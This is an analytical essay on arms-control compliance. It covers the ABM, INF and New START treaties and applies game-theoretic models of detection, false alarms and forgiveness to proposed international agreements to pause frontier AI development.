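On 13 December 2001 the United States gave Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine six months' notice that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Article XV allows a party to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* points out that this appears to let each party judge for itself. According to the State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001), the United States was withdrawing because other states and non-state groups were acquiring weapons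 of mass destruction and several states were developing long-range missiles. The notice contained no accusation against Russia and described relations with it as "cooperative rather than adversarial".

The table applies the four conditions to the radar dispute and to the withdrawal.

| Condition | Krasnoyarsk, 1983–89 | Withdrawal, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or wrong evidence | Not met. The radar's wider purpose was uncertain, but its location was plain and Moscow admitted the breach | Not met. The United States cited no evidence of Russian cheating |
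| Breaches that answered supposed breaches | Not met. The radar and SDI had separate origins, though each side's weapons research encouraged the other's | Not met. The United States used the treaty's exit clause |
| Both preferred mutual compliance | Partly met. Moscow wanted to keep the treaty, while Washington had doubts | Not met. The United States wanted defences that the treaty banned |
| Clarification or forgiveness could restore it | Not met. The Soviet explanation was false, and the dispute ended only when Moscow agreed to demolish the radar | Not met. Russia could not remove the stated threats by explaining its own conduct |

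Deliberate violation explains Krasnoyarsk, while the American withdrawal fits a mixture of the other explanations. The stated reasons for withdrawing concern third powers, but Iraq's missiles had already alarmed American officials in 1991, and the Clinton administration responded by trying to adapt the treaty. The Bush administration chose to leave, although Russian compliance had not become an issue in the meantime, so the change of government helps explain the timing. President Bush said he had discussed moving beyond the treaty with Vladimir Putin over many months (Bush 2001, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*).

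American doubts were older still. The United States instructed its negotiators for the 1988 review not to accept that mutual vulnerability, the idea behind the treaty, was a workable long-term basis for security (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*).

### Why a real violation did less damage

The ABM Treaty survived a deliberate violation, the radar at Krasnoyarsk, and later ended without an accusation of one. It survived the violation partly because the radar left a long response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point when answering it no longer helps. Analysts found the radar when it was about half built and thought its exterior might be finished by 1986. Even a working radar could not have stopped a missile by itself. A nationwide defence would also have needed many more interceptors, which the United States could expect to notice.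 It could therefore spend six years demanding a remedy without much military risk.

The American response was also limited. The United States did not suspend the treaty, and in December 1987 it signed the INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles while the radar was still standing. By late 1988, it was refusing to conclude any new strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. Gorbachev's government wanted further agreements more than it wanted the radar, so the refusal gave it a reason to comply. In March 1984, the Federation of American Scientists had already judged that the radar looked like an isolated event that the two sides could settle by negotiation.

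By 2001 the United States had less to gain from the treaty, even if Russia complied perfectly. In the earlier payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each side and mutual building 1. Suppose that a missile defence against smaller powers is worth an extra 3 points to the United States, whatever Russia does. Mutual building then brings it 4 points, more than mutual restraint does, so the game has become Deadlock for the United States and the threat of Russian retaliation cannot keep it in the treaty.

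If mistrust left over from Krasnoyarsk had driven the decision, the United States should have been more worried about Russia in 2001 than before. Its statements and its willingness to give up limits on Russian defences suggest it was less worried, though it may have avoided accusing Russia to protect relations. Russia's reply was mild too. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russian missiles could penetrate defences.

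Russia did retaliate in one respect. When its parliament approved START II, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, in April 2000, it listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START II (Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000)). On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. The United States had announced its withdrawal six months earlier, so neither side could have mistaken what the other had done.

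## The INF Treaty: disputed evidence or real violation

The United States did not accuse Russia of cheating when it left the ABM Treaty, but it gave Russian cheating as a main reason for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of three violations. The INF Treaty's collapse is a better candidate for a false-alarm spiral than the ABM Treaty's because much of the evidence was secret and INF inspections had ended long before.

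### What the treaty banned

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Each could inspect the other's missile sites until 2001, when the treaty's thirteen-year inspection period ended. After that they relied on satellites and other intelligence.

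According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the farthest distance it flew in a test. A cruise missile flies like an aircraft, and its range was the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. A cruise missile could therefore break the treaty without ever flying 500 kilometres, so a short test flight could not prove that it was legal.

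The treaty also allowed a country to test a naval or air-launched missile from land at any range, as long as the launcher was fixed and used only for tests.

### Two legal tests of one missile

Russia began testing a new cruise missile in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in the west of the country. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that American officials initially had no reason to think the missile was illegal, since Russia might have been developing it for ships or aircraft. They learned that it was ground-launched only later in the test series.

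*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, made public in November 2018, describes the tests. Russia first flew the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which the treaty allowed for a short-range missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned range from a mobile launcher.

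Neither kind of test was evidence of cheating by itself. Suppose analysts start with a 20% suspicion that Russia is building a banned missile. Legal programmes would also produce long flights from fixed launchers and short flights from mobile ones, so seeing both leaves the estimate at 20%. Now suppose analysts can compare the missiles used in the two kinds of flight, and their method reports a match in 80% of cases where the missile is the same and 5% where it isn't. A match is then 16 times as likely if the missile is the same, and finding one raises the estimate to 80%. The American case therefore depended on showing that both kinds of test used the same missile, and Coats did not reveal how analysts had done that.

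Some outside experts suspected a more innocent breach. In October 2014 a Russian newspaper quoted a Defence Ministry source who said that a naval cruise missile had flown 2,600 kilometres from a "ground-based platform" the year before, to save the cost of using a ship. The analyst Pavel Podvig pointed out that such a test would violate the treaty if the launcher was mobile. The breach would then have resembled an implementation error, because the missile was legal but the launcher was not. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the American finding drew on several tests, that Russia is not known to have offered this explanation in talks, and that Gottemoeller denied the violation was a technicality. Russia later deployed the missile on land, which is hard to explain as a testing mistake.

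### What the United States disclosed

| Date | American disclosure |
|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Officials mention their concerns to Congress |
| May 2013 | They raise the matter with Russia |
| January 2014 | They brief NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation, without naming the missile |
| November 2017 | A White House official names the 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Coats describes the tests |

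Two Republican senators asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate was considering in 2010. The Congressional Research Service thinks analysts probably needed more than a few launches to be confident. Their wait resembles the pooling of evidence described earlier and had the same drawback, since Russia had finished its test programme by 2015.

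American officials told Russia more than they told the public. By 2017 they had given it the launcher's Russian designation, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests, but had withheld their sources. Russia still complained in November 2018 that it had received no "objective data", according to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018). Coats said Russia kept asking for details to find out how the United States had caught it, while Russia said the Americans had invented the charge to learn about its missiles (TWZ's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018)).

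This secrecy made the American evidence a private signal, but it probably did not cause a misunderstanding with Russia. A guilty Russia already knew which tests had caused alarm, and an innocent one, though it might have wondered at first, would have learned this from the coordinates. The secrecy mattered more to the allies, who had to take much of the case on trust. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general would say only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December, days after Coats spoke, NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) called it a conclusion. By then the allies also had a political reason to show unity, because President Trump had already announced that he would leave the treaty.

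### Russia's denials and the January display

Russia at first dismissed the charge, saying it had investigated and considered the case closed. It acknowledged the missile only after the United States named it. In November 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described the 9M729 as an upgrade of a legal missile, the 9M728, and said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. The following August, Ryabkov (2019) maintained in *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's opening remarks at the briefing* that Russia had never hidden the missile.

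On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed foreign attachés and journalists a launcher and a container for its new 9M729 missile near Moscow. The missile was 53 centimetres longer than its predecessor, and its launcher carried four missiles instead of two, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. Russian officers said the extra length held a bigger warhead and a new guidance system. No American or other NATO officials came. The United States replied that displaying a container could not show how far a missile would fly, which was correct under the treaty's definition of range.

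Records of the long flights could have shown more. General Mikhail Matveyevsky said at the briefing that every surface-to-surface test at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the limit. Coats had said that some tests had exceeded it and that Russia refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

Physical evidence emerged later, during the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reports that fragments marked 9M729 were found in a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory after an attack on 5 October 2025. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile expert, found the parts consistent with the 9M729. A military source said the missile had flown over 1,200 kilometres.

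Ukraine has an interest in making the accusation, and Russia was free to extend the missile's range after 2019. Still, only the American account predicted such a range. The evidence was ambiguous to American analysts in 2008 and to outsiders for a decade, but it was probably accurate. So the first condition for a collapse caused by noise, that the alarm was false or still ambiguous when the treaty broke down, does not seem to hold.

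### The charges against the United States

Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty with three kinds of equipment.

| System | Russian charge | American reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland (Aegis Ashore) | They use the Mk 41 launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships | The land version lacks the software and equipment for Tomahawks, and nobody has fired a banned missile from it |
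| Target missiles for testing missile defences | Some fly about 1,000 kilometres and use motors from old Minuteman II missiles | The treaty allows old rocket stages for research, and the targets have never carried weapons |
| Armed drones | They fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile: unmanned, self-propelled, held up by aerodynamic lift and able to deliver weapons | They are reusable, and fly home after releasing their weapons |

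Both sides could see the target missiles and drones and disagreed only about what the treaty meant. The charge that the drones violated the treaty follows its wording fairly closely, but a drone that lands and takes off again works much more like an aircraft than a missile.

The charge about the launchers was harder to dismiss because it concerned their software, which Russia could not see by satellite. Earlier arms agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty did not. The Congressional Research Service judged that the launchers did not meet the treaty's definition of a violation, but suggested that the United States might take extra steps to reassure Russia.

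*Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) describes how the US Army's later Typhon system uses a variant of the Mk 41 launcher to fire Tomahawks from land. This shows why Russia worried about the launchers in Romania. It proves that the design can be adapted, but not that those launchers had the necessary equipment.

The second condition requires each side's breaches to be responses to the other's supposed breaches. Coats dates the start of the Russian programme to the mid-2000s, about a decade before the Romanian site became operational in May 2016. Russia deployed the 9M729 seven months after that and may have used the site as an excuse. The programme could still have been a response to earlier American plans for missile defence in Europe, since Putin threatened in 2007 to leave the treaty over them. But those plans involved interceptors, which the treaty allowed,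 so they gave Russia a reason to want different terms but no evidence that the United States was cheating.

### Two meetings and two offers

The INF Treaty had a forum for complaints, the Special Verification Commission, which had not met since 2000. Either side could demand a meeting, but the United States waited until November 2016, more than two years after its public finding. A second meeting followed in December 2017, but both ended without progress on the missile.

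On 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats in Geneva offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, an under secretary of state, argued that an inspection could not establish how far the missile could fly.

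Looking at a missile on the ground would probably not have been enough, but inspectors might have learned a good deal by measuring its fuel tank and examining its engine. The American refusal also left the question about the launchers unresolved. If the United States was right about them, it could have reassured Russia, though it would have had to reveal some details of a defensive system. Russia could have provided the test records that would have supported its denial, but each side wanted the other to disclose information first.

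In October 2020, after the treaty had ended, Putin suggested a more limited exchange. He offered inspections to confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the Romanian and Polish sites. The advantage was that inspectors would only have to look for the missile, not measure its range. The United States later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

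### China and the wish for different terms

The third condition, that both sides still preferred mutual compliance, was weak on the Russian side from early on. In 2007 Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told US Defence Secretary Robert Gates that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed, with US support, opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, but no other country joined. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance* describes an older grievance, that Gorbachev had agreed to scrap the Oka, a missile that Russian officers believed fell outside the treaty's limits.

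Russia could have withdrawn from the treaty legally but stayed in. Coats thought Russia wanted to keep the United States bound while it built missiles. This corresponds to the 5 points in the earlier payoff table for cheating against a partner who complies. Russia might instead have been staying only until it finished the missile. If so, the game was closer to Deadlock, and no American response was likely to bring Russia back into compliance.

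American preferences changed later and more suddenly. The Obama administration said the treaty served American interests, and the Trump administration agreed after a review in 2017. On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that he would withdraw, and cited China as well as Russia. China had never joined the treaty and was building missiles that the treaty kept the United States from matching on land. Perfect Russian compliance would not have removed that reason for leaving. The Army's later deployments also fit a concern with China, since it took its Typhon missile launcher to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in 2025.

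The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Would more patience have helped?

The fourth condition is whether clarification or forgiveness could have saved the treaty. American officials had tried clarification for more than five years by the time Trump announced the withdrawal. Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that exposure had at least kept Russia from deploying the missile, but Russia deployed it a year later.

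The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best argument for waiting longer, because the Soviet Union took seven years to start dismantling it. But the two violations were very different. The radar was enormous and immobile, whereas the 9M729 travels on trucks that are fairly easy to hide. Gorbachev also wanted a strategic arms agreement that the United States could withhold. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, relations were so poor that the United States had little of comparable value left to withhold.

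Suppose the United States gets 0 points a year if it complies while Russia cheats, 1 if the treaty collapses and 3 if Russia returns to compliance for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving at once is worth 10 points in all, and waiting one more year is worth 9 + 18p, where p is the chance that Russia complies by the end of the year. Waiting is worthwhile if p is at least 1/18, or about 6%. But p depends on what Russia expects, because Russia has no reason to comply if it thinks the United States will always wait another year.

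Waiting may also have done less harm than this. In early 2017, shortly before he became defence secretary, James Mattis told the Senate that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, though by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable".

The United States had also barely tried pressure. In December 2017 it announced economic measures against organisations that had worked on the Russian missile. It also announced research into a missile of its own, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not test it. It promised to drop both if Russia complied, which gave Russia a reason to do so, but Trump announced the withdrawal only ten months later.

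Critics thought leaving the treaty would reward Russia. Woolf (2019), in *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, cites two Democratic congressmen, Adam Smith and Jim Cooper, who said withdrawal gave Russia a "free pass". They had a point in the short term, because Russia could now deploy its missiles openly, while the United States had none ready and NATO said it had no plans for new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Supporters of withdrawal replied that a treaty only one side obeyed was no longer worth keeping. More patience might have worked if the United States had combined it with pressure, but there is little sign that explanation or forgiveness alone would have.

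### From moratorium to new deployments

In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy land-based intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States deployed them there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already fielded the 9M729 missile, with four battalions by American estimates.

Russia ended this moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its reasons, according to Liang, included Typhon's presence in the Philippines and Australia. Russia also complained about the Precision Strike Missile, a short-range American weapon that had flown farther than its original design limit of 499 kilometres. Three days earlier, Putin had said that Russia was mass-producing another intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which it had first fired at Ukraine in November 2024.

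Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia then fired 23 of the 9M729s at Ukraine, starting on 21 August. Podvig took the news as a sign that the moratorium had been real, according to TWZ's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025). The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann thought the news confirmed the missile's long range, which he had put at 1,700 kilometres or more. The two views are compatible, though Ukraine also recorded two launches in 2022, while the moratorium was still in force.

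Since 2019, each side has justified its deployments by pointing to the other's, which looks more like a spiral than anything that happened under the treaty. But the weapons are mostly real and visible, so noise is not sustaining the exchange.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and allowed inspections to verify compliance. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them and seeking Russia's defeat.

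In September 2025 Putin offered to keep those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The United States had not answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Trump rejected the offer that day, calling the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said he wanted a new one that included China (Arab News, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026). China has refused to join. Gottemoeller's *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) welcomes the aim of a better treaty but favours keeping the limits for another year.

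New START expired on schedule rather than ending over a false alarm, and it had no provision for a second extension. The Diplomatic Insight's *Trump Rejects Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* interprets Trump's charge of violation as a reference to Russia's 2023 suspension of the treaty, which Putin had announced in a televised speech. As with the INF Treaty, one of the American reasons for wanting different terms was that China had never signed.

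According to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), the two governments reportedly agreed to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, Blinova reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

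Without inspections, each side is becoming less certain about the other's arsenal. Each can count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, which New START's inspectors used to check.

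## AI restraint agreements when one violation could be decisive

The United States could spend six years demanding that the Soviet Union demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar because one radar could not change the balance of power. Rivals in artificial intelligence might have much less time. Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, think the first state to build it could gain a lead that no rival could reverse. A single hidden violation might then decide the contest and leave the victim no later chance to retaliate.

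### When punishment may come too late

In the original repeated game, with perfect detection, grim trigger and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and cheating 14. Cheating is worth more if a violation might win the contest at once and earn the violator 5 points a round forever after. If the chance of winning is above 44%, cheating is worth more than 30 points, and the threat of punishment no longer deters it. Greater patience barely helps, because a more patient state gives more weight to the future prize as well as the future punishment. If the chance is above 50%, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation.

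Cooperation is in danger when cheating itself can end the game, but less so when the game might end for other reasons. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last whatever the players do, a discount factor of 0.95 falls to 0.855, still well above the threshold of 1/2.

Leniency also becomes riskier, because a state can lose nearly everything by overlooking a decisive violation. Forgiveness after a response is also harder than in a cartel, where members can go back to their old quotas, because a state can't unlearn what its researchers discovered while a pause was suspended.

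Nuclear rivals can retaliate even after a surprise attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, offers no equivalent chance to retaliate. In its model, a state that waits doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival may go ahead anyway. Expecting a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't make either side more willing to wait. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory.

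Whether an AI lead would be decisive is uncertain. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals could probably keep up if AI improved military power gradually. The repeated game would then be a fairly good model of their rivalry.

### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan modelled a pause in developing the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their systems more capable while continuing safety research, but either may secretly break the agreement. The table shows the leader's payoff first and then the follower's, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

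| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan counts survival as worth 1 point and strategic control as worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 points and pausing 0.2. This gives:

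- joint restraint: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5;
- a successful breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2;
- a race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0;
- waiting while the rival breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

If monitoring exposes a secret advance within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheating country gets 3.2. If the probability of timely detection is q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This is no better than the 2.5 from complying if q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, which is called the deterrence bound.

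At that detection rate, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The rival holds back only because the risk of a race makes cheating no better than complying. If the rival valued a breakout at 4 points instead of 3.2, the necessary detection rate would rise to 50%.

Each country gains 1.5 points from a joint pause compared with a race, so the participation bound rules out monitoring that lowers either country's payoff by more than that. In Gan's example, findings arrive at random after a violation, and monitoring that would produce m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m points. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of detecting a violation requires about 0.032 findings a month. This lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 points, so both can accept it.

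The countries could not put enough points into monitoring to make a breakout unlikely to succeed. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would require six times as much monitoring and take 5.2 points from each country. Even if they put the full 1.5 points into monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

### A shrinking response window

A pause on AI research does not stop countries from installing more compute, the chips and data centres that AI research needs. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more compute and takes less time to catch up with the leader, whose research is paused, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

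When the pause begins, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. About 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge of the leader's advances spreading to it, and this help fades as the gap closes. The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff after that cost | Better than a race (1.0)? |
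|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The deterrence and participation bounds meet in month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. After that, the burden of monitoring well enough to deter cheating exceeds the benefit of the agreement.

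That date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the date moves earlier, to month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same verified safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, it moves later, to month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

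The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The example also assumes that a follower wins its strategic prize by overtaking the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If only reaching that milestone first were decisive, the follower would not win the prize by overtaking the leader during the freeze.

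The threat to restart may also not be credible. In the simulation behind the model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, double the figure in the payoff example. Given the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheat go ahead than join a race. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Rising monitoring costs then end the agreement in month 10.4.

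### What false alarms would change

Gan's monitoring can miss cheating, but its findings are always truthful. The calculations below, which are not Gan's, add false alarms to the same payoffs. Suppose that every alarm restarts the race, and that one sounds with probability f even if both countries comply. Compliance is then worth 2.5 − 1.5f. If cheating sets off a timely alarm with probability a, it is worth 3.2 − 2.2a. Deterrence therefore requires

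**a ≥ 1 − (1 − f)(1.5/2.2).**

| Chance of a false alarm | Alarm probability needed after cheating | Value of the pause before monitoring costs | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 2.50 | 18.9 |
| 10% | 39% | 2.35 | about 16 |
| 20% | 45% | 2.20 | about 12 |

The last column assumes that false alarms are equally likely whether or not anybody cheats. The chance of detecting real cheating still has to reach only 32%, but the countries gain less from the pause and so have less to spend on monitoring. If closer monitoring also produced more false alarms, the pause would end sooner. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% a month means an 11% chance of at least one false alarm over a year.

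False alarms also weaken the threat to restart. After an alarm, a country that restarts gains 0.4 points if its rival has cheated (1.0 instead of 0.6) but loses 1.5 if the rival has complied (1.0 instead of 2.5). A country judging for itself should therefore restart only if it is at least 79% sure of cheating. If it initially put the chance of cheating at 5%, an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate and 39% detection would raise its estimate to only 17%. The country would ignore the alarm, and a rival that foresaw this could cheat without prompting a restart.

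Countries avoid this problem if they agree in advance on how to respond to a public alarm, as the firms do in Green and Porter's cartel model. But a false alarm may then lead two compliant countries to resume a race that neither wanted.

The 79% threshold also depends on how much damage an overlooked breakout does. If it left the victim with −5 points instead of 0.6, restarting would be worthwhile at only 20% certainty. The deterrence bound would stay the same because the cheat's payoffs have not changed, but the country would have much more reason to act on weak evidence. Acting on a false alarm could also do more harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable a rival's threatening AI project instead of waiting, so a false alarm could lead to sabotage against a country that had complied.

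Leniency that works well over hundreds of rounds can require more monitoring than this agreement is worth. Suppose that a country restarts only after two independent findings, much as tit-for-two-tats waits for two defections. With truthful findings and a 12-month window, the countries would need three times as much monitoring to keep the chance of a timely response at 32%. That would reduce each country's payoff by 2.6 points, well above the 1.5 it gains from the pause. To use this rule within their budget, they would need a window of about 21 months.

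### Cheating that neither side wants

Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to superintelligence. They argue that a race could provoke a war, leave humans unable to control the system, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A state that understood these dangers would prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. The race would then be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

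In their example, each side gets 10 points if both show restraint and 1 point if both race. Their description implies that a state gets 2 points for racing against a restrained rival and 0 for showing restraint against a racing one, although their table swaps these two values. Using the values in the description, a state should show restraint if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Verification could miss a good deal of cheating and still provide that much confidence.

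Another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States estimates a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it races. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% confident of Chinese restraint. The example omits the risks of war and tyranny that Katzke and Futerman add later, but it shows how much the necessary trust depends on the payoffs.

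They differ from Gan mainly on what a lone racer expects to happen. Gan's payoffs include a 20% risk of catastrophe for a lone racer. If that risk were above 34% and nothing else changed, racing alone would be worth less than the 2.5 points from joint restraint. A country would then lose by cheating against a restrained rival, even without monitoring, though each country would still need some assurance that the other was holding back.

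Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat both games as possible. In their one-shot model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Take two equally capable states, a contest in which the loser gets nothing, and little uncertainty about what building a superintelligence would take. Their formulas then give three results, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be:

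- If it is less than about 1.6 times as bad, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Trust can therefore decide the outcome only in the middle range. When one state is ahead, the model also allows the leader to pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

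Fast detection matters in these models because it limits the cheat's head start. In *Part III* of a study of security devices built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) value continued cooperation at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If winning a race is worth 1.5 and an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is worse than cooperating as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Prompt detection might keep that chance near 50%. If winning is worth 2 instead, the limit falls to 56%, which leaves little room for delay in detection.

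In Aarne and Petrie's model, any detected violation ends the agreement, but they think a real agreement might recover if the violator had not gained too much. The violator could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to make up for the mistrust. Recovery would be difficult because the discovery of one secret data centre would make the other side suspect that there were others.

### Whether monitors could recognise cheating

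All these agreements need evidence that distinguishes cheating from compliance. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that no such evidence is available for AI. It calls a compliant AI research programme "indistinguishable" from one that violates a treaty, and recommends talks with China but no binding limits. If this is right, any evidence is equally likely under cheating and compliance (a likelihood ratio of 1), so no punishment could deter cheating.

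One of R Street's two historical examples supports this better than the other. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such programmes. But Japan left the naval treaty system openly in 1934, which better detection would not have prevented. That case shows the danger of planning a navy around limits a rival may abandon.

The claim also fits some kinds of AI work better than others. A few researchers testing a new algorithm may leave little trace, while a large data centre needs chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) measures the size of such sites by the number of H100s, a common AI chip, that would match their computing power. Sites that nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With active concealment, monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to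 100,000.

A cheat might instead spread its work over many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret, though MIRI is defending an agreement it drafted. For limits on research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, some aimed at covert projects. These proposals weaken the claim that verification is impossible, but they don't show how well it would work.

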